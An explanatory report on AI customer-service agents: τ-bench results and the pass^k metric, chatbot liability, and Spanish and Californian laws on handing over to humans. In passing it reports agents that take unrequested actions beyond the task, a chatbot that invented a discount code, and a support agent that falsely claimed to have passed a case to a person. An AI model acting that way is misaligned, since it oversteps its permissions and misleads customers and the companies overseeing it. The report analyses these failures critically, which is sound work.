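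In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and mentions both $54.04 and $41.64, however polite or confident its wording is.

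In the test, the software enforces some rules, but the model has to follow others on its own. The booking tool rejects any payment method that is not on the customer's profile. The baggage allowance, however, is only in the policy document, and the tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

Yao and colleagues also removed the policy document. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks, but only from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks, where the model had apparently succeeded mostly through common sense. An agent that relies on common sense could do well in a trial and still fail wherever a company's rules are unusual.

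### Why 90% success is less than it sounds

Companies need agents that get the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = (number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials)

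If three of a task's four trials succeed, three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 3/6, or 50%. The final score is the average over all tasks.

An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts at every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 43%. If eight customers make the same request, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets the wrong result. Programmers often use pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is practically 100%. That measure is useful for someone who can test eight programs and keep the best, but not for a customer who gets only one attempt at a refund.

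Real tasks differ in difficulty, so applying the simple power formula to an average success rate gives too low a figure. GPT-4o's 61% in the shop would give a pass^8 of 2%, but the measured figure was just under 25%, because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A company can let its agent handle the kinds of request it reliably gets right and send the others to staff.

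### Current scores and known faults

Later versions added harder tests. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the customer can also use tools, as in real technical support, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The newest text-based test simulates a bank with 698 internal documents, and the average task requires information from about 19 of them.

| Test | Best model listed | Success on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
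| Shop, 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Airline, 2024 | GPT-4o | 35% |
| Shop, airline and telecom, 2026 | Several | Over 80% |
| Bank, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% |
| Bank, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% |
| Bank, independent test | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% |

The other 2026 figures come from Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, and the independent result comes from Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking*. The setup of the bank test may differ between the two. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all four attempts 20.6% of the time, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.2 in March.

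An agent with an approved text doesn't have to invent a rule, but it still has to find the right document and apply the rule correctly. When Sierra gave the models in its March test exactly the documents they needed, the best still succeeded only about 40% of the time.

Many models also did what the customer wanted and then did something extra, such as opening a fraud dispute after replacing a card. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* describes similar behaviour in a private test of 711 business workflows. GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5, often because it created duplicate records or made other unnecessary changes. Toloka sells such tests, and outsiders cannot check its private tasks. But both findings are a reason to limit which tools an agent can use in each conversation, for example by not giving the dispute tool to an agent that is replacing a card.

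In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the best text agents completed about 85% of tasks, while voice agents completed 26–38% with background noise and interruptions. Identity checks were the main obstacle for voice agents, because an agent that mishears one letter of a name or e-mail address cannot find the account. Sending a code to the phone number on file would be safer than loosening the check to let honest callers through.

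Some of the tests' older tasks had a wrong answer marked as correct or allowed more than one reasonable result. Sierra fixed many of them after outside audits, including one by Amazon. In December 2025, Princeton University's leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed the results of one agent whose instructions had included examples from the test.

Checking the final database also misses some violations. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass after making a return without the explicit customer consent that the policy requires. Every failure counts the same, whether the agent gets a bag fee wrong or cancels the wrong flight. Most of the simulated customers want ordinary service, so a company also needs testers who lie, claim to be managers and ask for other people's accounts.

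### Should a company have to keep its chatbot's promises?

Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a company is bound by a deal its employee makes if the company's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the employee could agree to it, even if the company had privately forbidden the deal. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the doctrine should cover chatbots too. The company chooses the chatbot, puts its brand on it and can test it, while the customer cannot know which promises the company has approved.

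The difference from negligent misrepresentation matters when a customer has not yet lost anything. In 2026 a chatbot called Quinn at the dealership BMW Toronto offered a customer 27,162.79 Canadian dollars for his used car, exactly what he still owed on it, and booked an appointment to complete the sale. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), an employee withdrew the offer and explained that the chatbot had confused the amount owed with the offer price. Carscoops put the error at about $7,000 and reported that the customer had not known he was dealing with AI.

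The customer still had the car, so a claim for misrepresentation might have won him little compensation. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, he could have demanded the agreed price, and the dealership's care in testing Quinn would have been no defence. No court had to decide, because the dealership honoured the offer after the broadcaster CBC asked about it.

Some customers seek discounts they know a chatbot has no authority to give. In a Reddit post that Hinojosa discusses, the owner of a small British business described a customer who spent an hour talking a chatbot into an 80% discount. The chatbot made up a discount code, but the ordering system rejected it. The customer then paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The story is unverified, but it shows how customers can try to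 get around a working permission check through the staff who process orders.

Apparent authority protects only reasonable belief, so it would probably not help that customer or the man who got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet for $1. A useful test is whether the customer would have believed the same offer from a new employee. The transcript often provides the evidence, since someone who pressed for larger discounts for an hour has less reason to believe the offer than someone who asked a single question about a fare. Companies should therefore keep transcripts and give customers a copy.

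Companies object that this liability would discourage them from trying AI in customer service. Hinojosa replies that they already answer for junior employees and automated checkouts, and that innovation should not depend on customers paying for its mistakes. She also rejects standard disclaimers, because the company presents the chatbot as its official support channel. She is right about general warnings that AI can make mistakes, which leave customers to guess which answers are wrong. A specific notice deserves more weight. If a shop states in the chat window that discounts are valid only once they appear in the basket, customers can easily check, and the shop treats them fairly if it follows that notice.

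Holding companies to their chatbots' promises gives them a reason to prevent costly ones, but it would not have helped the people whose Instagram accounts were stolen. The owners had received no promise and took no part in the conversations in which strangers obtained their reset links.

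## Spain's customer service law and the duty to hand over to a person

Facebook's support agent claimed to be passing a case to a person when it had not even created a ticket. In Spain, many companies will soon be legally required to hand cases over to a person within minutes. Law 10/2025, which parliament passed in December 2025, sets minimum standards for customer service. Companies must adapt their existing services before 28 December 2026, according to the consultancy Management Solutions.

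### What Law 10/2025 requires

*Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) covers providers of basic services (water, gas, electricity, post, passenger transport, telecoms and finance), whatever their size. It also applies to other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain if they or their corporate group have at least 250 workers, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Foreign companies that sell in Spain have the same duties.

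Companies may use chatbots, but automated answering can't be the only form of customer service. A chatbot or phone menu must let the customer ask for a person at any point. That person has to answer in real time and identify themselves at the start.

| Duty | Limit |
|---|---|
| Connect a customer who asks for a person | Under three minutes on average, for 95% of requests |
| Answer a phone call | Under three minutes on average, for 95% of calls |
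| Transfer a dissatisfied customer to a supervisor | During the same call, or a callback that working day if the transfer would take longer than three minutes |
| Respond to a customer about an outage of a basic service | Two hours |
| Respond to a billing dispute | Five days |
| Resolve any other complaint | 15 working days |

Companies may not hang up on customers because the wait is long, and people who are 65 or older or have a disability get priority on the phone. Providers of continuous basic services, such as electricity, must take outage reports at any hour, though the law exempts some small energy and phone retailers.

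The waiting limit is ambiguous because it combines a percentage with an average. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person, and 90 wait one minute, five wait half an hour and five wait two hours. The company fails if 95 of them must each wait less than three minutes, but passes if the fastest 95 must wait less than three minutes on average, because their average is about two and a half minutes. On either reading, the slowest 5% have no limit. A company that measures its performance over a whole year could therefore comply even if those long waits all fell on a few nights with major outages, when customers most need someone to answer.

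Each year, companies must measure how well they meet the standards, have an accredited auditor check the figures, and publish the results. Smaller providers may do this every two years. The auditor checks that each measurement is within 5% of the true value. The law doesn't require the auditor to find out how many customers needed a person but never asked for one.

In a dispute, the company has to prove that it complied. But the law generally treats violations as minor, and Spanish consumer law normally sets fines for minor violations at €150 to €10,000. Even a €10,000 fine is less than a year's pay for one employee, though authorities can impose larger fines if the company profited from the violation.

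Banks and telecom companies follow their own sector's rules first. The amended banking rules also ban automated-only service, but banks need only answer calls as quickly as their staff and technology allow. EU payments law requires banks to let customers report a stolen card at any time.

### When a missed handover is dangerous

Most people who ask to speak to a person want help with a bill or a delivery, and a slow answer wastes their time. But in a few calls, the delay can cause serious harm.

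Suppose a customer reports a power cut and mentions a ventilator with four hours of battery left. A chatbot that promises power in six hours has met the two-hour deadline for a response, but the customer needs an ambulance or a generator. Another customer calls about transfers they did not make, and the money becomes harder to recover with every minute. A third customer, arguing about a debt, writes that they no longer want to live.

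The California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned that endless loops of automated replies can be especially harmful in sensitive or urgent matters, including disputed transactions and healthcare.

A right to speak to a person on request helps only customers who ask. The customer with the ventilator may believe the chatbot's estimate, and someone in a mental health crisis may not ask for anything. The company therefore needs triggers for a handover beyond the one the law requires.

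### How a sound handover works

1. Something triggers it. The customer asks for a person, mentions a dangerous topic, or has tried the same thing twice without success, or the agent is unsure of the answer. A program outside the model should check for requests and dangerous topics, because a model that misunderstands the call may also be confident in its answer. An electricity company can also mark the accounts of customers with medical equipment, so that the trigger doesn't depend on what they mention.
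2. The case passes to staff with the information they need. This includes the reason for the handover, its urgency, which identity checks the customer has passed, and what the agent has already done or promised. Staff should be able to see which facts come from the company's database and which from the customer. They also need the transcript, since the agent's summary may leave out the ventilator.
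3. Someone remains responsible throughout. Until a named employee accepts the case, the system keeps the line open and an alarm goes off if nobody responds. The customer gets a case number from the ticket system.
4. If nobody is free, the most urgent case goes to the front of the queue and the system takes a preset step. It can block a bank card, which staff can easily reverse, or give the number of the emergency services or a crisis line. A customer with an ordinary question can choose a time for a callback.

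The fourth step matters most when many customers call at once, as San Francisco's robotaxis did during the blackout. If every request were treated alike, the customer with the ventilator would wait behind hundreds of people asking when the power will come back.

The trigger for handing over to a person should be very sensitive on dangerous topics. If a handover costs €6 in staff time and can prevent a €3,000 fraud, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 500. Nearly all handovers at that threshold would be false alarms, so a company that judged its agent by how few unnecessary handovers it made would set the threshold far too high.

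### Why paying for avoided calls works against handover

Companies often judge AI support agents by how many conversations end without an employee, and some pay the vendor on that basis. Suppose a company pays €1 for each such conversation, and 100 of its 1,000 customers need a person. If the agent recognises all 100 and hands them over, the vendor earns €900. If it misses half of them, the vendor earns €950, even if those 50 customers gave up in frustration. The vendor earns another €50 if they come back the next day and give up again.

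| Step | What the payment encourages |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Ignoring doubts and hiding the option to ask for a person |
| Information | Little effort, since a conversation that staff finish earns nothing |
| Responsibility | Closing the case when the customer stops replying |
| Nobody free | Letting the customer give up instead of booking a callback |

Some software companies are adapting to the demand for handovers. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building them into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Companies that use Zendesk therefore no longer pay for both the AI and the employee in those conversations, but Zendesk earns nothing when its AI correctly hands one over.

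A better contract would pay €1 for each solved problem and each justified handover. The first vendor would then earn €1,000 and the second €950. Staff could judge which handovers were justified, and reviewers could check closed conversations for customers the agent should have handed over. The contract could also penalize the vendor for each urgent case the agent missed.

### How well AI systems recognise the need for a person

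Vendors usually advertise the share of conversations that their AI agents finish alone. That figure cannot show how often an agent should have handed over to a person, because a conversation counts as finished whether the customer got the right answer or gave up.

Utah's prescription pilot measured more, because physicians reviewed both the cases that the AI kept and those it handed over. By their judgement, the AI handed over 76% to 90% of the cases that needed a physician, depending on whether one physician's objection is enough to count a case as needing one. These results come from a narrow task with a fixed set of questions, whereas a customer can contact an electricity company about almost anything.

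*Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025) found much worse results for people at risk of self-harm. Pichowicz and colleagues sent 29 chatbots messages expressing increasingly serious suicidal intent. None met the original criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the other 14 were still inadequate. Common faults included failing to provide emergency contact information. Newer models may do better, but a shop's support agent has instructions about parcels and refunds, and its developers may never have tested it on messages about suicide.

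A company can run a similar test on its own agent. Testers would pose as customers and mention the danger indirectly, late in the conversation or in another language. Some should never ask for a person. The company should count missed handovers separately for each kind of emergency, since an agent that recognises every report of fraud may still miss the ventilator case. It should also measure how long an employee takes to respond, because an emergency that the agent recognises may still wait in a queue.

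### Companies that cut staff and then needed them

AI support agents make mistakes in tests, although Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that such an agent "does not make mistakes". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes his remarks. When Altman spoke, two large companies had already begun to regret relying too heavily on AI or were about to.

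Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person, though it kept the AI assistant.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant.

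Neither case shows that an AI agent missed an urgent call, and both companies continued to use AI. But the Australian case shows the risk of setting staff numbers by how many calls a bot is expected to prevent, because if that estimate is too high, the people who should take the handovers have already left.

### The rules in California, Washington and Brussels

California's governor signed a similar law, AB 1609, in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

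| | Spain | California |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | Under three minutes on average, for 95% of requests | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment |
| When staff must be available | Business hours, and at all hours for outages of continuous basic services | Business hours |
| Fine | Normally up to €10,000 | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each further violation |
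| Independent audit | Yes | No |

According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's summary, the appointment must be within one business day. That is reasonable for a question about a bill but far too late for fraud in progress. An earlier version set a five-minute limit and required a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach anyone, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). The final law waives its requirements in "extraordinary or emergency situations". This protects businesses from fines for a surge they could not have handled, but such a surge is likely to include the most urgent calls.

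The United States has no equivalent federal law. The Keep Call Centers in America Act would require call centres to disclose their use of AI and to transfer customers to a US call centre on request, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans' Access*. GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) records that the Senate referred the bill to a committee in July 2025. In June 2026 the California Senate Judiciary Committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

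EU law doesn't let companies make a chatbot their only contact channel, but consumers have no right to human contact that applies across all sectors. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* notes that the European Commission identified this gap in a review of consumer law. The planned Digital Fairness Act could close it. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Who's the fairest of them all*, a Commission official listed a "right to contact human" among the priorities for the proposal. The Commission first planned to publish the proposal in the third quarter of 2026. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, later promised it by the end of the year. It does not appear to have been published by early December. Even if the proposal includes the right, the European Parliament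 and the member states still have to agree on it.

### Does a right to a person only lengthen the queue?

Business groups opposed California's bill. In CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), the state's chamber of commerce argued that it would impose significant costs, could worsen service and might raise prices for consumers. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the earlier five-minute limit too rigid. Demand for customer service varies widely, so to meet a fixed limit at its busiest hour, a company has to pay staff who are idle at other times. If it doesn't hire more staff, more customers will ask for the same employees and everyone will wait longer.

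The direct cost can be modest. Suppose a company handles a million conversations a year, and the new right leads another 100,000 customers to speak to an employee for eight minutes each. That would take about 13,300 hours and, at €20 an hour, cost about €267,000, or 27 cents per conversation. Keeping waits short at busy times would cost more, and the company would probably pass some of the cost on to its customers.

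Customers are already worse off when they cannot reach anyone, even though this does not appear in the company's accounts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only about 13% of all respondents would wait 11 minutes or more. Many customers may therefore give up before California's 15 minutes are over, which could make it look as if few customers of a company with long queues wanted to talk to a person.

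The objection is strongest against a single time limit for every call. Under Spain's three-minute rule, a company gets as much credit for quickly answering a question about opening hours as for stopping a fraud, so it has little reason to put the fraud first. A law could instead set a very short limit for a few dangerous topics, with no exception for the slowest 5%, and allow callbacks for everything else. This would probably require fewer staff than answering every request within three minutes, and the company could still let its AI agent handle routine questions from customers who are happy with it.
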